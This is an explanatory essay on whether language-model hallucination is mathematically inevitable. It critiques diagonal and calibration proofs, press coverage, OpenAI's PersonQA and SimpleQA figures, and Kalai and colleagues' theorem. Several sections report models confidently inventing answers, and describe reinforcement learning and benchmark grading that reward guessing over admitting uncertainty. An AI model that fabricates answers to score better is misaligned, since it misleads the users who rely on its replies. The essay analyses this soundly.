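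The argument draws on two results from the 1930s. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states, roughly, that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Alan Turing showed that some yes-or-no problems are undecidable, meaning that no program answers them correctly in every case. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. Both results are correct, but they don't support Banerjee and colleagues' conclusion.

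To show that training data is always incomplete, the paper imagines a model stating that some true facts are missing from its own training data. If the statement is false, it is a hallucination. If it is true, the paper argues, nothing in the training data can verify it, so it is also a hallucination. This definition counts a true statement as a hallucination, although the paper's introduction describes hallucinations as plausible but incorrect. Gödel's work isn't needed to show that a finite corpus leaves some facts out, and a gap in the corpus leads to a false statement only if the model fills it with a guess.

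Next they claim that retrieving a fact from the training data is undecidable. This is wrong for a finite corpus, because a program can read every document in turn. Their proof lets the corpus grow toward infinity and replaces the search with the question of whether an arbitrary program accepts one particular string and no others. No program can answer that question for all programs, but a chatbot doesn't need to answer it to look up a date. Their claim about understanding a user's intent has the same defect, because they derive it from the retrieval claim.

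Banerjee and colleagues apply the halting problem to the stage when the model writes its answer. They reason that a model can't determine in advance where its output will end, and therefore can't determine what it will generate, so it might generate anything, including falsehoods. In practice, developers cap the length of the output, so the program is certain to stop. Even without a cap, the conclusion doesn't follow. A pocket calculator doesn't predict a sum before doing the addition, but it still adds correctly. A system can also check an answer after generating it and before showing it to anyone.

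They also assume that an ideal model exists, a program that answers every prompt perfectly, and claim that no fact-checker can always turn an ordinary model's output into the ideal model's output in a finite number of steps. On their own assumptions, a simple checker can do this by discarding the ordinary model's answer, running the ideal model and returning the result. Nobody has an ideal model, which is a good practical reason to expect checkers to make mistakes, but it is not a proof from undecidability.

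Finally, Banerjee and colleagues asked chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write a five-word sentence and keep adding statements in front of it about how many words were left, until no more were possible. The process never ends, so the complete answer would have to begin infinitely far back. All the chatbots deviated from it, and Banerjee and colleagues conclude that this one prompt verified all their claims. But a chatbot could truthfully reply that the task has no end. Suzuki and colleagues make a similar point about the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. The usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove it, and a model can say so instead of giving a false answer.

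Most language models give every string, including false ones, a probability above zero. This makes some of the paper's conclusion true, but only in the trivial sense that Kalai and Vempala had already set aside.

### Infinitely many failures with a small probability

Suzuki and colleagues replied to both papers in February 2025. They accept the diagonal argument but deny that it can explain any practical failure of a language model. They are also concerned about how the argument has been received outside computer science, and mention a Wikipedia article and a feature in *Nature*.

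As in their example of probabilities that halve at each step, failures on infinitely many questions can have a tiny total probability. Their general theorem, that suitable training can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, has three conditions:

- The questions in the training data are independent random draws from the same distribution as the questions users will ask.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
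- There are enough examples.

The theorem also requires every question to have at least one acceptable answer, which may be a statement that the question can't be settled. It doesn't require the truth to be computable, and it assumes nothing about grammar or meaning. The amount of data needed depends on the distribution of questions. To know in advance how much data will be enough, a developer also needs some information about the length of questions, such as a guarantee that at least 99% of them have no more than 200 characters.

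The training method in the proof has the model memorize the questions and answers it has seen and return an empty string for anything else. Suppose 1,000 common questions make up 99.9% of what people ask, in equal shares, and infinitely many rare questions share the remaining 0.1%. After 10,000 training examples, the chance that a particular common question has never come up is about 1 in 22,000. The model therefore fails on at most about 0.105% of users' questions on average, nearly all of them rare ones, even though it fails on infinitely many different questions.

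The missing mass, the probability that the next question is not in the training data, connects the reply to Kalai and Vempala's theorem. The memorizing model fails only on such questions, so its failure rate is at most the missing mass. For any fixed distribution of questions, the missing mass shrinks toward zero as the data grows, and the reply describes this limit. But the missing mass can shrink extremely slowly and may still be large for a corpus of any realistic size. Kalai and Vempala's minimum error rate applies to a finite corpus and depends on the missing mass at that size.

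In the general case, the amount of data needed to make hallucination rare can be impractically large. Suppose the alphabet has 27 characters, the letters and a space, and 99.6% of questions have no more than 20 characters. The formula in the proof then requires about 2 × 10^34 examples to get the hallucination probability below 1% with 99% confidence. Better training would not remove the problem in the worst case, because Suzuki and colleagues prove that the necessary amount of data also grows exponentially with the length of the questions, unless one assumes something about the truth or the questions. With too little data, every training method has some ground truth and some distribution of questions for which it is wrong at least half the time on average. Suzuki and colleagues take this as a reason to exploit the regularities of real language, as practical models do.

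Whether the memorizing model hallucinates also depends on the definition. Suzuki and colleagues count an empty reply as a hallucination unless it is acceptable. In the everyday sense, a model that repeats correct answers and otherwise gives empty replies never hallucinates, even with ten training examples, though it isn't very useful.

The main argument against the diagonal proofs succeeds. If a chatbot regularly invents citations, the cause must be its data, its training or the way it produces answers. The argument does not show whether anyone can collect the right data at a reasonable cost.

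### The open-world reply

Bowen Xu, a researcher at Temple University, argues in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) that hallucination is inevitable, but he rejects the 2024 proof. He is not the Xu who led the 2024 paper, and he has three objections to it.

His first objection is that the proof counts every kind of error as hallucination, including errors that an adversary creates by changing the standard. He imagines a tester who asks a model for 1 + 1 and rejects the answer 2 because the correct answer is now 3. When the model learns to say 3, the tester changes the answer to 4, and later rejects "I don't know" as well. No model could pass this test, so we learn nothing about a model from its failure.

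He also objects that real inputs and outputs have a maximum length, so the number of possible questions is finite and a large enough training set could in theory contain them all. This undercuts the claim about infinitely many errors, though the training set would be far too large to build. And he rejects the assumption that each question has only one correct output, since people can express the same meaning in many ways and "I don't know" is not simply a wrong answer.

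Bowen Xu agrees with Suzuki and colleagues that more data can make hallucination rare when future questions resemble past ones, a condition he calls the closed world. But he thinks a generally intelligent system has to work in an open world, where new tasks keep appearing and the future may not follow the patterns of the past. He illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time every day and concludes that it always will be, but is then slaughtered.

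He then distinguishes two types of hallucination. In false memorization, a model contradicts something in its training data, and developers can in principle correct this. In false generalization, a model extends what it has learned to a new case and gets it wrong. He considers this type inevitable, because no finite experience can guarantee that a generalization will hold. He thinks a separate program that detects errors doesn't solve the problem, since it also has to generalize to new cases.

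This is a fair criticism of the condition that training and use share one distribution. News events, new products and new laws all violate it. But his argument establishes less than his title claims. It shows that a generalization may be wrong, not that it will be, and he doesn't estimate how often it will be. His categories also weaken the case. He classifies errors caused by a changing world, such as a model naming a former capital of China, as outdated knowledge rather than hallucination. Yet a changing future is one of his main reasons for adopting the open-world assumption, and the turkey's mistake could easily count as outdated knowledge too.

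He argues that models could avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by answering "I don't know", but he rejects this as a general remedy because a useful system must go beyond what it has memorized. For example, a model that has learned 1 + 1 = 2 and *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* should be able to work out 1 × 2. That is a good reason not to abstain on every new question, but it doesn't rule out a model that works out 1 × 2 and answers "I don't know" when asked for a stranger's birthday.

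## 2024 to mid-2025: how magazines and newspapers reported the proofs

Scientific American published Lauren Leffer's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* in April 2024, about three months after Xu and colleagues released their diagonalization proof. Leffer cites that proof and Kalai and Vempala's theorem about calibrated models.

The headline makes the strongest claim in the article. According to the subheading, only "some amount" of hallucination is inevitable and there are "ways to minimize it", which roughly the last third of the article describes. "Never stop" could mean that chatbots will go on hallucinating as they do now, or that the rate will never reach exactly zero. The article supports only the second meaning, but someone who sees the headline in search results can't tell which is meant.

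### What Leffer reported about the two theorems

Leffer summarizes the diagonal proof briefly and well. She writes that language models can't learn all computable functions, so there will always be solvable problems they can't solve. She doesn't explain that the proof defines the correct answers so that they differ from the model's.

The overstatement comes from the researchers, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, who wrote in a joint email to the magazine that for any model there is "a part of the real world that it cannot learn". Their theorem doesn't establish that the failures lie in the real world. The email also lacks the condition "if used as general problem solvers", which they added to their abstract the following February.

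One critic, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Leffer that the proof appeared to be accurate but was too broad to give much insight into why particular hallucinations happen. He added that models also hallucinate when given simple requests. The article's opening example, a legal brief in which ChatGPT had invented more than six court cases, supports him, because a computer can easily look up whether a case exists.

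Kambhampati himself says "there's no way to guarantee the factuality of what is generated". This is weaker than the claim in the headline, because a system without that guarantee can still make very few errors.

Leffer keeps the second theorem's essential condition, calibration. She writes that any *calibrated* language model will hallucinate, and that reducing calibration can make a model more factual but introduce other flaws. Santosh Vempala told her that an uncalibrated model might write formulaically and repeat itself more than a person would. She doesn't mention that the theorem covers only arbitrary facts.

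Her definition of calibration is also wrong. She describes it as a process by which developers adjust a model to favor certain outputs, but in the theorem it is a property of the model's probabilities. The sentence originally gave the reduction of bias as an example of calibration. The magazine corrected this on April 5, but the new version still describes a process. Ordinary pretraining pushes a model toward calibration, but a reader could conclude that developers add it on purpose and could leave it out.

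### The other explanations, and who gave them

Two of Leffer's sources explained hallucination without a theorem. One of them, Dilek Hakkani-Tür, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, pointed out that models always produce an answer, even on topics missing from their training data. This was a fair description of many chatbots in 2024, but developers can train a model to abstain. Leffer does not discuss chatbots that answer "I don't know".

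Amr Awadallah, the chief executive of the AI company Vectara, argued that a model trains on far more text than it can store, so it loses details and fills in the blanks. Larger models could store more, he said, but they would be slower, costlier and worse for the environment. These are reasons to expect errors while storage is expensive, but not a permanent limit.

Awadallah also had a commercial interest in the subject. Vectara publishes a leaderboard of hallucination rates, and he was developing a hallucination detector and AskNews, a chatbot that takes its answers from recent news articles. His company benefits if customers believe that a language model can't be trusted alone and that an additional product makes it safer. Leffer describes his position and his products, so readers can allow for his interest. But she gives no evidence beyond his own statement that AskNews is "significantly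 more accurate" than a model alone.

The academics in the article recommend similar remedies. Kambhampati wants to combine models with verifiers, either people or other programs. Hakkani-Tür works on systems that draw on fairly reliable sources such as medical literature, company documents and Wikipedia. The proofs mostly don't cover such systems. The headline is about chatbots, but the theorems are about the models inside these products.

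In January 2025 *Nature* published a news feature by Nicola Jones saying that hallucinations can't be stopped but can be limited. Scientific American's headline and subheading also combined a claim of impossibility with a promise of improvement, and the claim of impossibility is easier to cite on its own.

Some coverage emphasized reducing hallucinations. *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations*, in the computer scientists' association magazine Communications of the ACM, treats this as a task that will probably take several techniques. Farquhar, a researcher interviewed for the article, described a statistical method for detecting hallucinations and acknowledged its main limitation, which is that it doesn't work when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

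### Newer models that hallucinated more

In spring 2025, news coverage shifted from proofs to measurements. On April 16, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, which it trains through reinforcement learning to write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), published the same day, reported that o3 hallucinated 33% of the time and o4-mini 48% on a test called PersonQA, compared with 16% for the earlier reasoning model o1.

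Five days later the blogger Simon Willison (2025) noted that the card's short section on hallucinations was "gaining a lot of attention". In it, OpenAI said it had expected o4-mini's result because small models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It had also observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate, but said that finding the cause would take more research.

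Two outlets based nearly opposite headlines on this paragraph. BGR's headline, *ChatGPT o3 Hallucinates More Than o1, And OpenAI Has No Idea Why*, leaves out the partial explanation, although the article says more mildly that the cause is unclear. The Tom's Guide headline, *OpenAI's leading models keep making things up*, ends with "here's why", although OpenAI had offered only a partial explanation. Tom's Guide also reported that both new models had underperformed on PersonQA. OpenAI wrote that only about o4-mini, and o3 answered more questions correctly than o1.

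According to the blog post *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?*, The New York Times, TechCrunch and Forbes all covered the increase in hallucinations, and some people interpreted it as a sign that AI progress had hit a wall. In June, Axios described the Times article as suggesting that hallucination rates get worse as models get smarter. It also quoted Tim Sanders, a vice president at the software marketplace G2, who disagreed. Sanders thought reasoning models hallucinate more because they "take more swings at the plate". He also wanted people to use generative AI twice as much as they did, which would benefit G2 because it helps businesses find software.

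Axios called hallucination a "foundational feature" that some researchers believe nobody will ever fully fix, but it cited no theorem. Its article opened with the charge that AI companies could do more and were putting speed and scale first. Sanders told Axios that chatbots could indicate how confident they are in an answer, but that companies have no real incentive to make them do so because "Accuracy costs money". If he is right, some of the errors persist because of business decisions rather than mathematics.

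### What the PersonQA figures measure

PersonQA consists of questions about people, with answers drawn from publicly available facts. OpenAI describes it as a test meant to elicit hallucinations, so a score of 33% doesn't mean that a third of o3's answers in ordinary use were false. A year earlier, Leffer reported rates of 3 to 5 percent for the best models on Vectara's leaderboard. Those rates come from a different test, so the higher PersonQA score doesn't show that hallucination increased.

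OpenAI reports two numbers for each model, the share of correct answers and the hallucination rate. They add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is probably the questions the model declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues later broke down results from SimpleQA, another OpenAI test, in this way. The last two columns below assume that the remainder is declined questions, and they do not appear in the system card.

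| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Not answered | Wrong, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. One would expect this if o3 did as well as o1 on the questions o1 answered and guessed at most of the others with moderate success. The published totals can't confirm this, because they don't show results for individual questions. But they fit OpenAI's comment about o3 making more claims and Sanders' baseball metaphor, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea of a wall, since o3 gave the correct answer more often.

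The metaphor works less well for o4-mini, which answered 21 more questions than o1 but got 11 fewer right. Explaining that result requires OpenAI's point about small models.

If only correct answers count, o3 beats o1 by 59 to 47, but subtracting a point for each wrong answer puts o1 ahead by 31 to 26.

The difference between o1 and o3 was smaller on SimpleQA, a test of about four thousand short factual questions. The hallucination rate was 44% for o1, 51% for o3, and 79% for o4-mini. News reports that gave only the PersonQA figures therefore used the test with the larger gap between o1 and o3.

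### Why the rise is evidence about training

An impossibility theorem applies equally to every model that meets its conditions, so it can't by itself explain why one such model hallucinates more than another. The diagonal proof covers o1, o3 and o4-mini, but doesn't predict a hallucination rate for any of them.

Kalai and Vempala's minimum hallucination rate can differ between models, but a minimum only explains why a rate can't go lower. OpenAI had already built a model that hallucinated on 16% of the PersonQA questions, so the 33% rate of its next one wasn't mathematically inevitable. OpenAI controlled what had changed between the two, including the models' size, data and post-training. The system card doesn't separate these causes, but researchers working with open models have isolated some of them.

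Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) ran the clearest experiment, reported in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used reinforcement learning to train four small open models on competition mathematics. In the standard version, a model earned 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" was worth no more than a wrong answer. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as a mathematics problem missing an essential number. Standard training reduced the rate at which models declined these questions, in some cases by 80% or more, and afterwards the models almost always made up an answer.

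Song and colleagues next replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. With this change, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined to answer 79% of one set of unanswerable word problems, up from none. It also declined 70% of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, up from 1%, even though all its training problems were mathematical.

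The remedy lowered accuracy on solvable problems by up to 5 percentage points on most tests, and by up to 10 on one test with only 40 problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly learned to decline mathematics problems. Recognizing that a problem lacks a number is also different from recognizing that one can't recall someone's birthday. Still, the experiment shows that one change to the reward can produce this kind of hallucination and another can remove most of it.

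Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* that the answer depends on how the models were trained. They compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same or related models on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Models trained first on worked examples of reasoning and then with reinforcement learning became more accurate on both tests. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Models trained with only one of the two stages mostly became less accurate. The largest drop, from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA, was in a model trained with reinforcement learning alone.

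These results are weaker evidence about hallucination than the paper's title implies, because Yao and colleagues measured only correct answers. By that measure, o3 would count as an improvement on o1. A third paper, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), tested twelve models on three benchmarks designed to measure hallucination and found significantly more of it after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long chains of reasoning. So the increase that journalists reported was probably not limited to OpenAI's models. As a remedy, the paper's subtitle proposes a form of reinforcement learning that takes factuality into account.

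OpenAI's next generation of models soon reversed the trend. In August 2025 the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that OpenAI had trained the models partly to reduce factual hallucinations. On prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on, the share of false claims was 65% lower for the reasoning version of GPT-5 than for o3. An AI grader scored the claims and agreed with human checkers 75% of the time, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the drop is large.

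On SimpleQA without web access, the same model's hallucination rate was only slightly lower than o3's, at 40% compared with 46%. The small reasoning model improved much more, with a rate of 26% compared with 75% for o4-mini. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 22% compared with 24%, because it mostly declined to guess where o4-mini had answered wrongly. These are reasoning models too, so training a model to reason doesn't have to make it hallucinate more.

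Progress hasn't been steady since. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* shows that one GPT-5 model's hallucination rate on SimpleQA rose from 49% to 52% between its August and October 2025 versions. In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reported that connecting models to relevant documents had begun to make them more accurate, "but not 100%".

### The coverage enters the research literature

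In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues published OpenAI's paper on why language models hallucinate. They write that "many have argued that hallucinations are inevitable" and cite two pieces of journalism, Jones's feature in *Nature* and Leffer's article in *Scientific American*, along with the diagonal proof by Xu and colleagues. Both journalists also describe how to limit the problem, which the citation leaves out.

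In a four-author paper, Adam Kalai and colleagues disagree with all three and argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Leffer had used a theorem by Kalai and one of those colleagues, Santosh Vempala, to support her case.

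## September 2025: what OpenAI's paper proved about base models

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, dated September 4, 2025, Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem about why pretraining produces models that state falsehoods. They also argue that falsehoods remain after post-training because of how the field scores its models, but only the theorem implies that any hallucination is inevitable.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with errors from models that had already gone through post-training. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each made up a different title for his doctoral dissertation. A theorem about base models can explain where such errors start but not why they remain after post-training.

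### The Is-It-Valid problem

The theorem rests on the idea that generating valid answers is at least as hard as recognizing them. Kalai and colleagues make this precise with a sorting task they call the Is-It-Valid problem.

In the paper's setup, a tester draws a question and tosses a coin to decide whether to show an answer from the training text, which is assumed to contain no errors, or a randomly chosen wrong answer to that question. The task is to tell whether the answer is valid, and "I don't know" counts as valid. Spelling is easy to judge because "Greetings" is right and "Greatings" is wrong wherever they appear. Birthdays are hard because nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. In the paper's invented examples, "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" is valid and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" is an error.

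A language model assigns a probability to every answer, so anyone can turn it into a sorter that accepts answers with a probability above a chosen threshold and rejects the rest. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at 1 divided by the number of wrong answers, which for a birthday is 1/364, or about 0.27%. After tails, the tester shows each wrong date with that same probability, so the sorter accepts a date if the model gives it a higher probability than the tester gives each wrong date. If the number of wrong answers varies between questions, the smallest number is used to calculate the threshold for all of them.

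### The bound and its proof

For any model, the theorem states that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (largest number of valid answers ÷ smallest number of wrong answers) − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, and the misclassification rate is the share of the tester's items that the sorter gets wrong. The fraction in the middle is 2/364 for birthdays, because each question has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so the fraction is at least 1 and the inequality doesn't guarantee that the model makes any errors.

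The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. The answers above the threshold together make up some share of the model's output and some share of the training text, and δ is the difference between the two shares.

The proof deals separately with the sorter's two possible mistakes, one of which is accepting a wrong answer. Half the tester's items are errors, drawn from 364 wrong birthdays, so she shows each wrong birthday with probability 1/728, and accepting it adds that much to the misclassification rate. The sorter accepts a date only if the model generates it more than 1/364 of the time, so each accepted wrong answer adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate.

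The other mistake is to reject a valid answer. Suppose the sorter rejects valid answers that make up 20% of the training text. This adds 10 percentage points to the misclassification rate, because only half of the tester's items come from that text. If δ is zero, 20% of the model's output must also lie below the threshold. Nearly all of that output must be wrong, because each question has at most two valid answers and the model gives each rejected answer a probability of at most 1/364. If δ is above zero, the share of output below the threshold may be up to δ smaller, so the proof subtracts δ.

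Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of text, although a particular model design can add other errors. Their reasoning doesn't depend on neural networks or on predicting one word at a time. They point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

### Birthdays, with and without abstention

Suppose people ask a model for birthdays, and its corpus covers 80% of the people they ask about. Every answer in the corpus is a date, never "I don't know". For the missing 20%, a calibrated model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold, so the sorter rejects all the dates, including the right ones. The misclassification rate is 0.10 and δ is zero. The minimum error rate is 0.20 − 2/364, or about 19.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

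The table compares this model with others that abstain.

| What the model does | Misclassification rate | δ | Minimum error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses for all the missing people | 0.10 | 0 | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Guesses half the time for the missing people and otherwise abstains | 0.10 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| Abstains for all the missing people | 0.10 | 0.2 | None | 0% |
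| Also abstains for an eighth of the people it knows | 0.15 | 0.3 | None | 0% |

Abstaining raises δ because "I don't know" is above the threshold but never appears in the corpus. When the model abstains for all the missing people, its whole output lies above the threshold, compared with 80% of the training text. In the last row, the model abstains on 30% of all questions, and δ rises to 0.3. The inequality still holds, but any error rate satisfies it, including zero, so the theorem doesn't imply that this model must make errors.

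In a December 2025 talk about his work with Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala gave a rough version of the result: a model will hallucinate if it can't distinguish valid statements from invalid ones. He immediately added, "Now this can't be true", because a model could say "I don't know" every time. The calibration term, δ, resolves the contradiction. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), the notes of a lecture Adam Kalai gave at MIT, shows that δ is close to 1 for a model that always abstains.

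The lecture notes also describe a model that perfectly matches the source of its training text. This model has a δ of zero and never errs, so calibration alone doesn't cause errors. A calibrated model has to err when it also lacks the information to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is normal after training on a finite corpus.

Putting "I don't know" into the corpus doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 10% of the answers about birthdays in the training text are "I don't know." A calibrated model learns to give that answer 10% of the time too, and for a person missing from its corpus it guesses the other 90% of the time. People wrote "I don't know" when they lacked the answer themselves, which gives the model little information about the gaps in what it has learned.

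Kalai and Vempala's minimum depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus. Kalai and colleagues use the new theorem to extend it to models that answer questions and can abstain. The extension needs a lot of data because, for 99% confidence, it subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* from the minimum, where *N* is the number of training examples. That is almost 12 percentage points with a million examples and half a point with a billion.

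### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The theorem matters for base models because pretraining pushes δ toward zero. Let *P* be the share of the training text above the threshold and *Q* the share of the model's output. Now multiply the model's probability for every answer above the threshold by 1 + α, and rescale all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. Pretraining tries to minimize a quantity called the loss, which is lower when the model gives the training text higher probability. The adjustment changes the loss by

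ln(1 + α*Q*) − *P* ln(1 + α)

For small α, this is approximately α(*Q* − *P*). If *Q* and *P* differ, a small α with the opposite sign to *Q* − *P* lowers the loss. So if no small adjustment can lower a model's loss, *Q* must equal *P*, and δ is zero.

The argument depends on the model being flexible enough to make this adjustment and on training that produces it. Neither is certain for a real network, but the requirement is modest because δ only compares two shares at a single threshold. Even a useless model that gives every string the same probability has a δ of zero. The GPT-4 measurements Kalai and Vempala had cited also suggest that real base models are well calibrated.

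Post-training has a different objective, and nothing in the derivation stops δ from growing when developers reward a model for declining to answer.

### Where the errors come from

Because the theorem links generating text to classifying it, Kalai and colleagues can draw on decades of research into why classifiers make mistakes. They focus on three causes, which differ in how much engineers can do about them.

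Kalai and Vempala had studied facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. Engineers can add missing facts to the training data or connect the model to a search engine, but if nobody has published a person's birthday, the model can only abstain or guess.

Models also make errors when they represent the task badly. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Meta's assistant and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly, with some answers as high as 7. The question contained the information they needed, but these models receive the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so they don't process its letters one by one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company as V3, reliably gets the count right by first spelling out the word, which shows that engineers can remove this kind of error.

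The trigram model, which must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" from the words "out of" alone, is an older example. It falls under a separate theorem for questions with exactly one valid response:

error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/*C*) × (lowest misclassification rate for that type of model)

*C* is the smallest number of choices for any question. With two choices and a lowest misclassification rate of one half, the error rate is at least one half. The inequality has no δ, so miscalibration can't bring the error rate below this bound. Abstention can't either, because the theorem counts everything except the one right answer as an error. A better type of model did eliminate the trigram's errors.

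Engineers can do least about errors caused by computational hardness. Suppose someone asks a model to decrypt a message without giving it the key. If the encryption is secure, no efficient program can distinguish the true message from a random one, so the misclassification rate is about one half. With a million possible messages, a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong more than 99.99% of the time. Better engineering can't change this unless it breaks the encryption. But "I don't know" is a valid response here too, so a model that gives it makes no error.

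Kalai and colleagues also mention two other causes of error: falsehoods in the training data and questions unlike anything in it. They suggest that some models may get "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" wrong because the question is rare in training text. Developers can work on both problems.

A model can avoid errors from any of these causes by abstaining, but only if it detects that it is likely to be wrong. The prompt about "DEEPSEEK" told the models to give a number only if they knew it, and they gave wrong numbers anyway.

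### "Inevitable only for base models"

Kalai and colleagues dispute the claims of Jones, Leffer, and Xu and colleagues in one paragraph of the paper, which begins "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." To show that other systems can avoid hallucinating, they describe one made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. The database covers a limited list of questions, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, and the calculator handles sums such as 3 + 8. The system replies "I don't know" to everything else. They add that their theorem implies that a language model that doesn't err must be miscalibrated.

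The opening sentence is a little too broad about base models. Elsewhere, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes three that never err: one that always abstains, one that repeats random training examples, and one that matches the source of the text exactly. The first two predict text badly, and the third would need an impossibly large corpus. The theorem is about base models that predict text well after training on a limited corpus.

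The word "only" can also mislead, because the inequality holds for assistants too. Post-training lowers an assistant's minimum error rate only to the extent that it makes δ large. If a post-trained model still answers questions about people it didn't see in training as often as such questions are answered in its corpus, the minimum stays the same.

The database and calculator are enough to disprove the claim that every language model must hallucinate, because any counterexample will do, even a simple one. The example also fits what Das and Srivastava later proved in Kalai and Vempala's older framework, that a model avoids hallucination only if it never outputs anything from outside its corpus. They describe the alternatives as scattering and spiking. A model that scatters its probability over many unseen statements mostly produces falsehoods, and one that concentrates it on a few has no basis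 for choosing the true ones. The database does neither. The calculator produces sums that nobody has stored, but the dilemma doesn't apply to them because sums follow rules.

The example is less convincing as an answer to people's worries about chatbots. They want an assistant that accepts any question in any wording, draws inferences and writes at length, and the database does none of this. The database also avoids the hardest part of abstention, which is determining whether it has the answer, because it either contains an entry or doesn't. A neural network has no list of what it has learned and has to estimate how likely it is to be right. Even if its estimates were perfectly calibrated and it answered only when it was at least 95% sure, one in 20 of the answers it gave with exactly 95% confidence would be wrong. To reach zero errors it would have to abstain whenever it was less than certain,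 and it might then answer very little.

Errors are harder to avoid in long answers because Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they say it would be natural to consider degrees of error. If a biography makes 50 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, about 39% of these biographies will contain at least one falsehood.

The example also does not rebut Xu and colleagues under their own definition of hallucination, which, read literally, counts "I don't know" as a mismatch whenever the reference function gives another answer.

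The counterexample shows that a system can have an error rate of zero, but not how much such a system could do, and the theorem sets no upper limit on that. Developers can keep adding entries and tools, and a system that covers one company's holiday policy might be useful with a small database. In a talk about the paper he wrote with Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said there was no reason that post-training couldn't reduce hallucination "all the way down to zero in principle". Nobody has proved otherwise for a system that may abstain, but neither he nor his co-authors offer a method for doing it in a general assistant.

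### OpenAI's list of misconceptions

On September 5, OpenAI published a post by Kalai and colleagues explaining the paper to general readers. The post ends with five common claims and a reply to each.

| Claim | Reply |
|---|---|
| Improving accuracy will eliminate hallucinations, because a model that is always right never hallucinates. | Accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions are unanswerable. |
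| Hallucinations are inevitable. | They are not, because models can abstain when uncertain. |
| Only larger models are intelligent enough to avoid hallucinating. | Knowing its limits can be easier for a small model. |
| Hallucinations are a mysterious glitch. | Researchers understand the statistics that produce them and the evaluations that reward them. |
| Measuring hallucination only takes a good test for it. | One good test has little effect against hundreds that reward guessing. |

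The replies about accuracy and inevitability are easy to confuse. The first is that no model can answer every question correctly, and the second is that a model can avoid giving false answers by declining to answer. For example, a model that can't find out someone's unlisted birthday will never score 100%, but it can say it doesn't know instead of inventing a date.

Other sentences in the post are easy to misread without the list. In the comparison with pet photographs, Kalai and colleagues write "some errors are inevitable" about an algorithm that has to name a birthday for every pet. They also call hallucinations "a fundamental challenge for all large language models", which describes current products, including ChatGPT, and is compatible with the reply that hallucinations are not inevitable.

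The post supports its reply about small models with the example of a question in Māori. A model with no Māori can decline to answer, while one with some has to work out how confident to be. The post adds that being "calibrated" takes much less computation than being accurate. It uses the word to mean that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, whereas in the paper's theorem it means that a model's output matches the statistics of its corpus. A model that abstains at the right moments is well calibrated in the first sense but badly calibrated in the second, so the post is consistent with the paper's result that a model that never errs must be miscalibrated. Kalai and colleagues use the theorem's sense in the version of the paper that *Nature* published in April 2026, where they write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated".

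Even in the post's sense, calibration doesn't prevent hallucination. The paper gives the example of a model that answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time. That model is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches its accuracy.

### Why guessing pays

If post-training can change a model so that the theorem no longer applies, something else must explain why assistants still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most use binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer.

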